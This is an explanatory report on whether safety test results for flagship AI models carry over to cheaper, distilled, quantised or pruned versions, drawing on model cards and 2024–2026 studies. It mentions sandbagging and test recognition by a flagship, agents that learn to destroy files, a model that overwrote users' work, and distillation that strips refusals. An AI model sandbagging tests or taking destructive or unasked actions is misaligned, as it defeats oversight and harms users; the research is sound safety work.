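| 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | Less capable than 3.1 Pro | None reported |
| 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | No material increase over 3.1 Pro | Cybersecurity only |
| 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | No material increase over 3.1 Pro | Cybersecurity only |
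| 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Its own test results | All areas |
| 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | No material increase over 3.7 Flash | None reported |

The company's rules require the full set of tests before a new frontier model's first release. Later versions need the full set again only if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, which the company judges partly from general benchmarks. None of the Flash model cards gives a figure for "material".

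In May, Google DeepMind stopped describing its new Flash models as less capable than the flagship. By July that description would have been hard to defend, because the company reported that 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on all ten published measures. On DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, 3.1 Pro scored 12 per cent, 3.5 Flash 37 per cent and 3.6 Flash 49 per cent. The company acknowledged that 3.6 Flash was excellent at coding and agentic work, but found no material increase in the areas where it looks for severe risks. It had replaced a ranking that outsiders could check against published scores with an expert judgement that they could not check.

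One of those areas is machine-learning research. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, 3.6 Flash scored 63.9 per cent and 3.1 Pro scored 42.6 per cent. A reader might well call that a material increase. The company could answer that capability could rise considerably before reaching the threshold, since Gemini 3 Pro had been substantially below even the alert level for this area in November. The full tests in August support that answer, because the newer 3.7 Flash was still below the alert level.

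The August results are less reassuring for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind found that some experts could get accurate and usable information from 3.7 Flash at every stage of both scenarios it tested. Average scores were modest, and the experts had to steer the model to get certain details, so the company placed it below the critical level. But 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold, which Gemini 3 Pro had not. The company revised its framework in between, so the two thresholds may differ.

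The cards don't show whether the ability appeared with 3.7 Flash or was already present in 3.5 or 3.6, because the company's extra testing of those two covered only cybersecurity. Both earlier models were very probably below the critical level, since their stronger successor was. The inherited conclusion therefore seems to have been right, but it didn't show that the margin was shrinking.

The 3.8 Flash card goes back to relying on another model's test results, now with less room for error. When Google DeepMind released 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, it ran new tests of their hacking ability because earlier models in the series had reached the cybersecurity alert threshold. By September, 3.7 Flash had reached the alert thresholds for both cybersecurity and weapons. Google DeepMind reported no extra tests of 3.8 Flash in either area, even though it described the model as an advance in software engineering.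 A buyer could reasonably ask why reaching an alert threshold led to new tests in July but not in September.

### How small increases add up

If each model a vendor releases is "not materially more capable" than the one before it, the last could still be materially more capable than the first, because small increases add up. This can't happen if each model is "less capable" than the one before it.

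Suppose a vendor fully tests a model and scores it at 52, against a danger threshold of 60. The vendor treats a rise of up to two points as immaterial and compares each new release with the previous one. The next five releases score 54, 56, 58, 60 and 62. None triggers a new full test, but the fourth reaches the threshold and the fifth is ten points above the tested model.

Comparing every release with the last fully tested model solves this problem. In this example, the second release would be four points above that model and would trigger a new test while still below the threshold. Google DeepMind's published comparisons follow this approach. The company compared both 3.5 and 3.6 Flash with 3.1 Pro, and 3.8 Flash with 3.7 Flash, so no card relies on a model that had inherited its own result.

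Even the flagship's test results may come from an earlier version than the one released. Google DeepMind ran its full set of weapons tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then judged that the final version had not materially changed and ran only limited extra tests on it. That is sensible when a model is still changing shortly before release, but a vendor tracking drift has to measure it from the version that was fully tested.

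A vendor must also be able to detect the increase it has decided to allow. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 50 has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a two-point rise could not be distinguished from chance. Detecting it would take nearly 5,000 questions for each model, or fewer if both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones. Few tests of dangerous skills are close to that size. With a small test, the vendor can instead set a fixed limit, such as a full retest after every third release, whatever the scores.

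### Thresholds the flagship has already crossed

A flagship's results can rule out a dangerous ability in a smaller model only if the flagship itself stays below the threshold for that ability. Luna can therefore inherit the finding that it is below Critical, but not that it is below High, because all three GPT-5.6 models reached High. OpenAI gave the August releases of Sol and Luna the same ratings. In cybersecurity, High includes automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, so Luna still needs its own safeguards and reliable refusals.

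Evidence that a model lacks one dangerous ability also covers only that ability. A clinic could be certain that Luna cannot break into a hardened network and still not know whether it gives safe advice about medicines.

New flagships have fewer rule-outs for smaller models to inherit. The GPT-5.6 rule-out dates from July, and in September OpenAI's *Safety overview* announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Critical is the top of the scale, so Astra had no cybersecurity rule-out to pass on to cheaper models. A vendor in that position has to test the cheaper model, treat it as equally dangerous, or show that it is weaker than an older flagship that stayed below the threshold.

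For GPT-6.2, released in November, the answer differs for each kind of risk. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's ratings for Astra, the flagship, and Sol, the cheaper model. The last column follows from those ratings.

| Area | Astra | Sol | What Sol can inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical | Nothing |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High | A finding that it is below Critical |
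| AI self-improvement | High | Below High | A finding that it is below Critical, but not that it is below High |

Sol has a lower rating than Astra for AI self-improvement, but Astra's results cannot establish that rating. Sol could be weaker than Astra and still exceed the threshold that Astra crossed, so OpenAI needed evidence about Sol itself.

In biology, Sol could inherit Astra's rule-out, provided that Astra's tests measured its full ability. Mowshowitz doubts that either model deserves a Critical rating in biology, but he is not confident. He notes that scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly from the previous generation and worries about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a flagship sandbagged, the error would carry over to every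 smaller model ruled out on the basis of its results. Testing the smaller model could help expose the error, because testers would have a reason to re-examine Astra if Sol outscored it on a dangerous skill.

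## Does safe behaviour survive distillation?

A small model that lacks a dangerous ability can still misuse the abilities it has. Vendors often make small models by distillation, with a stronger model as the teacher. In experiments, students have often turned out less safe than their teachers, and sometimes less safe than they were before the training. A student distilled from a flagship may therefore pick up its skills without becoming as safe.

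### What the student learns to match

In the simplest form of distillation, the student learns to predict the text of the teacher's answers, one token at a time. The training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

loss = −Σ log P_student(next token | prompt and answer so far)

The sum runs over the tokens of the teacher's answer. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.6, that token adds −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 to the loss. If the probability is 1, the token adds nothing.

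The student can also learn to match the teacher's probabilities. At each step, the teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which carries more information than the single token it goes on to write. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities:

forward KL = Σ P_teacher(v) × log[P_teacher(v) / P_student(v)]

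Here the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Reverse KL swaps the two models in the formula, and the choice matters for safety. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant whether to double a dose. The teacher gives a probability of 98 per cent to a word that begins a refusal and 2 per cent to "Yes", while the student gives them 60 and 40 per cent. Forward KL is then 0.42 and reverse KL is 0.90, because reverse KL heavily penalises the student for giving a high probability to a word that has a very low probability under the teacher. *PolicyAlign* (2026), a method for training models to follow a safety policy, uses reverse KL for this reason.

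The engineer must also decide which model writes the training text. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. A student that trains only on the teacher's text gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. For example, if the teacher never begins an answer with "Yes, you can double it", its text contains no example of how to continue safely after those words.

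### Why refusals can disappear

The data used for distillation may contain few refusals. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek gave its large R1 model safety training, then distilled it into smaller models using about 800,000 samples of its output. DeepSeek documented no safety training for the smaller models. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), one of these smaller models gave harmful answers to 30.5 per cent of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 14.5 per cent for an ordinary chat model of similar size. The two models came from different versions of Qwen2.5, so distillation may not explain the whole gap.

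Distillation can also overwrite safety training that the student already had. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested this using only harmless data in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took small Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models that had already learned to refuse, and distilled a larger model from the same family into each one. The data was drawn from about 15,000 everyday instructions with answers. Half of the loss was for matching the text and half was forward KL.

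They ran each experiment with and without the chat template, the markers that show a model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. All the finished students used the chat template in the main tests. The table gives some of the attack success rates, in per cent.

| Student and test | Before distillation | Distilled with chat template | Distilled without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
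| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 30.8 | 17.8 |
| Gemma, AdvBench | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Gemma's attack success rate more than tripled on SORRY-Bench but rose by only 4 points on AdvBench. A vendor that ran only AdvBench would have missed most of the decline in safety.

The change also showed in the models' internal activity. A model's "refusal direction" is the difference between its average internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. In the Gemma student distilled with the chat template, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction was less than half that in the original model. In the student distilled without the template, the gap hardly changed.

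Leaving out the template is only a partial remedy. Llama still became much less safe, and all three students gained less in usefulness, so a vendor has a commercial reason to keep the template. Budathoki and colleagues attribute most of the loss of safety to the student's use of the template. But when only the teacher or only the student used it, the students stayed about as safe as before. The student may learn more from a teacher that uses the same format, and so lose more of what it had learned before. Usefulness scores for the mismatched pairs would help decide between these explanations.

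Adding refusals to the training data can make a student model less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three students on its answers. On a separate test of 3,150 prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1 per cent of the time. All three students gave unsafe answers more often after training: Gemma's rate rose from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent, Qwen's from 5.7 to 8.3 per cent, and Llama's from 12.5 to 13.9 per cent, although the rise for Llama was not statistically significant.

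Zhang and colleagues suspected that the teacher's more sophisticated answers were the cause. An automatic grader classed 57 per cent of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33 per cent as borderline cases, which discussed a sensitive subject carefully without giving dangerous help. A student could learn to discuss such subjects without learning where to stop. When the researchers trained only on the simple refusals, Llama's rate fell to 5.9 per cent and Qwen's to 4.0 per cent, both below their original rates. Gemma's was 12.0 per cent, still more than double its original rate.

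Overwriting less of the students' earlier training is unlikely to be the main reason the smaller dataset helped, because their scores on school mathematics fell about as far as they had with the full dataset. This drop also shows that safety training can weaken a small model's other abilities even when it succeeds.

### Does a safer teacher produce a safer student?

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studies deliberative alignment with seven teacher models and six student models. The teacher reads a written safety policy, reasons about how it applies to a request, and then answers. A filter removes poor examples, and the student trains on the remaining reasoning and answers without seeing the policy.

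Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but they did not reliably produce safer students. Some large, safe teachers made a given student less safe than smaller teachers did. So a vendor can't work out a student's refusal rate from the flagship's or from the difference in their sizes.

The method helped in some cases. It cut the attack success rate for a Qwen student with 7 billion weights from 68 to 18 per cent under an automated jailbreak test that revises its attack after each failure. For a Llama student with 1 billion weights, the rate fell only from 88 to 68 per cent.

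When students still gave unsafe answers, they often did so inconsistently. Pathmanathan and Huang collected eight answers to each harmful prompt and found that many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try produced safe ones more than half the time. When a student wrote an unsafe answer, its internal activity was closer to that of its base model (the model before distillation). The researchers then picked, from each set of eight, the answer whose internal activity least resembled the base model's, which cut the attack success rate by about 28 to 35 per cent on average, depending on the test.

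That result suggests that the base model's unsafe tendencies persist through the new training. Generating eight answers to every request is less promising as a product feature, because it would cancel much of the saving from using a small model. Buyers therefore have reason to ask which model the student started from as well as which model taught it.

### When safety does carry over

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used SafeLM as the teacher. SafeLM is a small model whose developers built safety into its pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from web text. They rewrote moderately unsafe documents to be safer and turned the worst ones into refusals and educational articles. SafeLM was very safe but not very capable. It averaged 27 per cent on four tests of general ability, while an ordinary model of the same size averaged 48 per cent.

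Shang and colleagues wanted to give the ordinary model SafeLM's safety without its weaknesses. They distilled SafeLM into it in two ways, one using text written by SafeLM and the other using text written by the ordinary model itself. For comparison, they gave another copy of the ordinary model only the usual safety training after pretraining, and distilled a further copy from a teacher with only that training. They then fine-tuned every model on harmless school mathematics problems and retested its refusals. The table shows average attack success rates over four tests, in per cent.

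| Model | Before mathematics training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Usual safety training only | 2.58 | 14.16 |
| Distilled from a teacher with the usual safety training, on the student's text | 1.78 | 15.82 |
| Distilled from SafeLM, on the teacher's text | 0.31 | 15.47 |
| Distilled from SafeLM, on the student's text | 0.16 | 5.16 |
| SafeLM itself | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The two SafeLM students would have looked nearly the same to a buyer before the mathematics training. Afterwards, the student that had trained on its own text had a third of the other's attack success rate. It also kept its general ability, averaging 48 per cent.

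Robust safety seems to have required both a teacher with safety built in and training on the student's own text. Shang and colleagues looked at points where the ordinary model tended to write harmful words and found that on-policy distillation made those words far less likely, while off-policy distillation had a much weaker effect. The two methods also used different directions of the KL loss, so the source of the text may not explain the whole difference.

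The method worked less well across model families. A Llama student with 3 billion weights, distilled from SafeLM, had an attack success rate of 1.70 per cent before the mathematics training and 11.57 per cent after it. With the usual safety training instead, the rates were 0.55 per cent and 18.74 per cent. A vendor that chose between the two by their scores at release would have picked the one that was less safe after the mathematics training.

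A release-day score can mislead in this way because a refusal test measures only a model's current behaviour. Two models can refuse equally often when one has changed deeply and the other has learned only superficial refusals that leave its earlier tendencies in place. Further training can remove those superficial refusals even if nobody intends it to. If the clinic fine-tunes its small model on old appointment letters, the brochure's refusal score will be for an earlier version of the model.

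On-policy distillation has limits too. When Shang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the later training, the distilled student lost its advantage over the usual safety training once the harmful share reached 20 per cent. They also tested only one teacher. *EOPSA* (2026) finds that once a student has begun an unsafe answer, the teacher's guidance becomes less useful towards the end of it. Training on the student's own text gives a vendor a better chance of preserving safety, but the vendor still has to test the result.

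### Unwanted traits in clean-looking data

Distillation can also pass on behaviour that the vendor doesn't want. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal, had it write data such as sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to the animal. A student model trained on the filtered data still picked up the preference (summarised in Tang, Anand and Paulo, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026).

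Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the models' shared starting point. A simplified version of their argument uses squared error as the loss. Suppose the teacher and student begin with identical weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small step d. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. A training step that pulls the student's output towards the teacher's moves the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJd. The dot product of that movement with d is proportional to dᵀJᵀJd, which equals |Jd|² and so can't be negative.

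The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the input is a list of numbers and the teacher's step concerned animals. The argument doesn't prove that any particular trait will transfer. It also doesn't apply to models that start from different weights, because each has its own J.

Tang and colleagues found that, in some models, how often the teacher uses each number can carry much of the effect. They drew new sequences at random, keeping only the teacher's number frequencies. This preserved between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect in small models from the Pythia family, but no more than 36 per cent in the OLMo family. Somebody reading the sequences one by one would see nothing wrong.

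Unlike a preference for an animal, a weakened refusal can do harm. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher's loss of safety reaches its student. They weakened a teacher's refusals to five degrees and had each weakened version answer harmless prompts. They then trained a separate student on each set of answers, plus a control student on answers from the unaltered teacher. Their transfer ratio is the student's increase in attack success rate, compared with the control student, divided by the teacher's increase, compared with the unaltered teacher. A ratio of 0 means none of the loss of safety transferred, and 1 means all of it did.

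The Qwen2.5 teacher passed on more of the damage as it got worse. At the strongest setting, its attack success rate rose from 4 to 92 per cent, and the student reached 60 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the control. The student's 54-point excess over the control was 0.61 of the teacher's 88-point rise. The change in Llama-2 was more abrupt. Its student stayed at 5 per cent or below until the teacher's rate passed 45 per cent, then rose to 25 per cent and finally to 33 per cent, a ratio of 0.32. The test had only 100 prompts, so the smaller ratios are unreliable.

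The control students hardly changed, unlike the students that Budathoki and colleagues trained on harmless data. One likely reason is that each control student learned from text that an identical model had written, so training had little to change.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents that can delete files and close accounts. The researchers trained a teacher to choose destructive actions, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks such as listing folders and writing reports. They filtered out every plan that mentioned deletion or anything similar and trained a student on the rest. They tested the student on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete the file or take a reversible step such as archiving it.

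The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5 per cent of trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model. Some of that rise came from distillation in general. A control student, whose teacher had trained on the same tasks with reversible actions in place of destructive ones, reached 6.9 per cent. In a more realistic test, where agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect, the student permanently destroyed something in 33.9 per cent of runs, compared with 11.2 per cent for the control student and 6.4 per cent for the original model.

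Dang and colleagues had a second language model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. It removed one plan out of 1,200, and students trained on the rest were no safer. The first filter may even have helped pass on the bias, because it discarded between 39 and 84 per cent of the biased teacher's plans, and the selection that remained could itself reflect the bias.

### Does the student need the same base model?

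Study results are mixed on whether unwanted traits pass only between models with the same starting weights. If they do, most vendors could ignore these traits when they distil a large flagship into a small model. The two models have different numbers of weights, so they can't start from the same ones unless the vendor makes the small model by cutting down the flagship.

| Study | Same base model | Different base models |
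|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | Preference transferred | Little or no transfer |
| König and colleagues | Up to 61 per cent of the teacher's decline | Not tested |
| Dang and colleagues | Destructive choices up 34 points | Up 9 points from Llama to Qwen |
| Tang and colleagues, on the teacher's text | Typical gain of 35 points in Pythia | Typical gain of 1 to 3 points |
| Tang and colleagues, on the student's text | Preference transferred | Transferred in 26 of 30 pairs |

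The result for Llama and Qwen is weak evidence. One of the three Qwen students was less destructive than the original Qwen model, and Dang and colleagues reported no matched control for this pair. The matched control for Llama rose by nearly 6 points without a destructive teacher, so a similar effect could explain much of the 9 points.

Dang and colleagues also distilled a Llama model with 8 billion weights into one with 3 billion, which is closer to what a vendor does with a flagship. Destructive choices rose by 13 points on average, although one of the three students made none. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the hidden signal carried over between two variants of one OLMo model but not between different families, which offers some support for treating a model family as an intermediate case.

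Tang and colleagues provide the best evidence that teacher and student need not share a base model. The typical gains in the table count only students that beat every control, and most students whose teacher was built on a different model did not. When students trained on their own text, however, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. On-policy distillation, the method that best preserved SafeLM's safety, may therefore also be good at passing on faults, which gives a vendor that uses it more reason to check the teacher first.

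It is too early to say how large the risk is for commercial flagships. Tang and colleagues worked mostly with tiny models and preferences for animals, trees and colours. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls the effect apparently brittle and leaves closed frontier models for future work. Researchers gave the dangerous teachers their traits, but flagships have faults of their own. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, sometimes overwrote a user's work, and a vendor distilling such a model could not rely on a filter to keep that behaviour out of the student.

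### Copying a model without permission

All these experiments assume that whoever trains the student wants it to be safe and can test it. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Authorised distillation takes place within a company or under a permissive licence. In adversarial distillation, outsiders copy a model's abilities, often in breach of its terms of use.

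Who distils a model affects which safety evidence is available. A vendor that distils its own flagship can use the teacher's full probabilities, include its own safety data, and rerun its own tests on the student. An outsider usually has only the teacher's text and tends to collect it for the abilities it wants, such as coding or mathematics. The Forum warns that the resulting models may be strong at coding but have learned little or nothing from the original's safety training.

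Anthropic has claimed that "illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also acknowledged that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones for customers.

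Anthropic has a commercial interest in that claim, which is too general. An outsider who copies a model can add safety training, and an authorised student model can lack it, as DeepSeek's documentation of its own small models suggests. But a copied model certainly lacks a link to the original's safety evidence, because the original vendor never tested it, does not monitor it and won't correct its faults. Describing a model as "trained on Claude's answers" therefore gives a buyer no evidence about how safely it behaves.

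### Which claims to retest

A vendor should retest every behaviour it wants to claim for a distilled model, because none of the flagship's good results reliably carries over. Bad results are more useful as a guide to what to test. If the flagship has a known fault, the vendor should look for it in the distilled model, even if the training data looks clean.

To support claims about refusing harmful requests, the vendor needs to test with more than one set of prompts, since Gemma's results on AdvBench and SORRY-Bench differed so much. It should also test in the languages and the format that customers will use. In the study of o1-mini's refusals, Qwen's unsafe answers rose by less than 2 points in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese but by 6 points in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. A deployer that writes its own software could easily leave out the chat template. When Budathoki and colleagues tested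 their Gemma student without it, the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was 71.5 per cent, 20 points higher than with the template.

One answer per prompt is too few to test a student model reliably. If the student answers a certain request unsafely one time in eight, a single try will miss this 87.5 per cent of the time. Eight independent tries will catch it about two times in three (1 − 0.875⁸ ≈ 0.66).

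If customers can fine-tune the model, the vendor should fine-tune a copy on harmless data and repeat the refusal tests. In Shang and colleagues' study, one round of fine-tuning on school mathematics was enough to reveal differences between the student models. The vendor can then publish the scores from before and after fine-tuning, or tell customers that its refusal results apply only to the model as sold.

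To show that an agent acts cautiously, a vendor needs to test it on ambiguous tasks in which its actions take effect. The student models that deleted files scored close to the original model on general knowledge and mathematics, and nearly all of them obeyed when the instructions explicitly forbade destruction. A vendor that ran only those tests would have approved them. Vendors should give the same ambiguous tasks to the teacher, the student and the student's base model to find out where any unsafe behaviour came from.

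A developer has to test the exact student model it plans to sell. Dang and colleagues trained three students with the same method and the same pair of models, but the students' rates of destructive choices were 8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 per cent. A pass for one training run is therefore weak evidence that the next would pass. Retesting at this scale takes little computing time, since all of their experiments together needed about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

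To test the clinic's claim about medicines, the vendor could send the distilled model the same 300 messages that the flagship received, eight times each, through the software the clinic will use. Repeated answers to one message aren't independent, so 2,400 clean answers would be weaker evidence than clean answers to 2,400 different messages. If the clinic plans to train the model on its own letters, somebody has to send the messages again after that training.

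## Does safe behaviour survive quantisation and pruning?

Quantisation and pruning alter the weights of the model the vendor tested, whereas distillation produces a new model. Copies stored at 8 bits have usually behaved much like their originals. At 4 bits, results vary with the method and the model, and some copies have lost most of their refusals with little loss of quality in their other answers. Removing half of a model's weights, or rounding its weights to 2 or 3 bits, usually does more damage.

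### How rounding changes the weights

Quantisation rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step size s:

stored value = s × round(w / s)

In the example below, the step is the largest weight, 0.7, divided by the largest whole number available. At 8 bits that number is 127, so the step is 0.7 / 127 ≈ 0.0055. At 4 bits it is only 7, so the step is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1.

| Weight at 16 bits | At 8 bits | Error | At 4 bits | Error |
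|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.000 | 0.7 | 0.000 |
| −0.312 | −0.314 | −0.002 | −0.3 | +0.012 |
| 0.148 | 0.149 | +0.001 | 0.1 | −0.048 |
| 0.043 | 0.044 | +0.001 | 0.0 | −0.043 |
| −0.021 | −0.022 | −0.001 | 0.0 | +0.021 |

If each weight multiplies an input of 1, the results add up to 0.558 at 16 bits, 0.557 at 8 bits and 0.500 at 4 bits. The 4-bit total is about 10 per cent below the 16-bit total, and the two smallest weights have been rounded to zero.

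One large weight can force a coarse quantisation step on all the weights that share it, so engineers divide the weights into small groups, each with its own step. Storing the extra steps takes memory. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), the "4-bit" model copies needed 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64 and 5 bits with groups of 32.

### How pruning chooses what to remove

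Pruning methods differ in how they score the importance of each weight or layer. The simplest score is the size of the weight. A method called Wanda multiplies that size by the typical strength of the weight's input, which engineers measure by running sample text, called calibration data, through the model.

Some graphics chips run faster if two of every four weights are zero. An engineer pruning the first four weights in the table by size would remove 0.148 and 0.043. But if the input to the 0.043 weight is usually ten times as strong as the other inputs, Wanda scores that weight at 0.43, keeps it, and removes −0.312 and 0.148. If that input is strong only for dangerous requests, and the calibration data contains none, the weight scores close to zero and Wanda removes it.

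### Why refusals can change while accuracy holds

Popular 4-bit methods such as GPTQ and AWQ also use calibration data, often 128 passages of ordinary text. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard methods try to keep the quantised model's outputs on that text close to the original model's. A method can do this well and still change how the model responds to harmful requests, because the text contains none.

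A refusal may also rely on few weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that the regions critical to safety made up about 3 per cent of a model's parameters. Removing them compromised safety but did little harm to usefulness. Wei and colleagues looked for those regions deliberately. However, the survey *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) reports that standard pruning scores tend to rate safety-related weights as unimportant, so ordinary pruning could remove them by accident.

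The first few words of an answer largely determine whether the model refuses. If "Sorry" is only slightly more likely than "Sure", a small rounding error from quantisation can make "Sure" more likely, and the model then continues from that opening. A general knowledge test doesn't include harmful requests, so its average score would not reveal this change.

### The early comparisons

Two 2024 studies compared several compression methods on Llama 2-generation models. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) scored three models with 13 billion weights on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. The 8-bit copies lost less than 3 points out of 100 on every measure. The 4-bit copies of Llama 2 Chat lost no more than 5 points, and one improved from 54 to 76 on recognising immoral actions.

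Quantising Llama 2 Chat to 3 bits with GPTQ lowered its general knowledge score by only about 8 points, but lowered its score for avoiding toxicity by about 50. The model largely stopped following its instructions to avoid toxic content. Pruning half the weights lowered scores by more than 5 points on at least three measures. At 3 bits, the choice of calibration text could also change GPTQ's scores by as much as 15 points.

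*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) also found that quantisation did less harm than pruning. On a truthfulness test, a 7-billion-weight model scored 57.7 before compression, 57.8 at 8 bits, and 55.3 or 56.3 at 4 bits, depending on the method. With half its weights pruned, it scored between 29.7 and 57.5.

Some changes in bias did not show up in average scores. In a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model, 8-bit rounding raised measured age bias by 9.4 points and lowered bias against combinations of race and gender by 1.2 points. Heavily pruned models scored as less toxic only because they wrote gibberish, which the automatic grader counted as harmless.

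### What studies of newer models found

The safest 4-bit quantisation method for one model can be the least safe for another. In a study of how quantisation methods affect safety and reliability, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested two models on 1,067 difficult safety questions. The table shows the percentage of safe answers.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
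| Original, 16 bits | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK left Llama's safety intact but lowered Mistral's by more than 8 points. Human raters who checked some of the Llama results judged 7.4 per cent of the original model's answers unsafe, compared with 7.8 per cent with QUIK and 13.5 per cent with 2-bit QUIP#.

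*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights each. Some versions used AWQ or GPTQ, and others used GGUF, a file format popular for running models on laptops. For each format, the table gives the largest change in any model's refusal rate, as measured by an AI judge.

| Format | Largest change, in points |
|---|---|
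| GGUF, 8 bits | 2.6 |
| GGUF, 6 bits | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5 bits | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 51.4 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions refused at least 10 points less often, although their answer-quality scores fell by less than 2 points or rose. The worst case was a Llama model with 1 billion weights, whose refusals fell by 68 points on the study's main measure while its quality improved. A deployer who checked safety only if the quality results looked wrong would have approved this model.

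Studies also disagree because they measure different things. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) quantised Qwen3 4B to 4 bits and found almost no change in truthfulness and a 3-point fall in accuracy on a bias test. The model's compliance with deceptive requests rose from 43 to 54 per cent. Its compliance with more plainly harmful requests rose from 15 to 19 per cent, but with 300 prompts, this increase could easily be chance.

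A smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, appeared to fare much worse. At 4 bits, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 57 to 78 per cent, but 42 per cent of its answers were repetitive nonsense. Its score on a multiple-choice truthfulness test rose by 3 points. Nonsense can therefore make a compressed model look either safer or more dangerous, depending on the grader, so testers should count it separately, as Kharinaev and colleagues did.

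Recent results mostly show that pruning makes models less safe. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that small models refused 66 to 97 per cent of unsafe prompts before some of their layers were removed, and 29 to 51 per cent afterwards. But pruning aimed at unsafe behaviour can improve safety. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), it raised the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 55.7 to 93.2 per cent. The effect depends on what the pruning score rewards, which is usually fluent text.

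### Why the 4-bit results disagree

Kaya's experiments suggest that refusals depend on the particular rounding errors in a copy, not just on their size. In a test of 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0 per cent at 16 bits and 34.8 per cent at 4 bits, while Qwen2.5 3B's compliance rate hardly changed. But when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request, the 4-bit Qwen2.5 continued into harmful content 24.2 per cent of the time, compared with 18.0 per cent for the original. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

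The compressed Llama refused 54 jailbreak prompts that the original had answered, but it answered 13 that the original had refused. It also refused more of the harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks.

Kaya then tested whether any change of the same size to the weights would have had the same effect. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, Kaya made six copies of each model by adding random errors of the same size as those from 4-bit rounding to the original weights, and made other copies by adding the actual rounding errors multiplied by −1, ½ or 2. The average change across the random copies was close to zero, although individual Llama copies ranged from 7.3 points less compliant to 6.5 points more. Scaling the actual errors changed behaviour roughly in proportion, and reversing their sign reversed the estimated effect.

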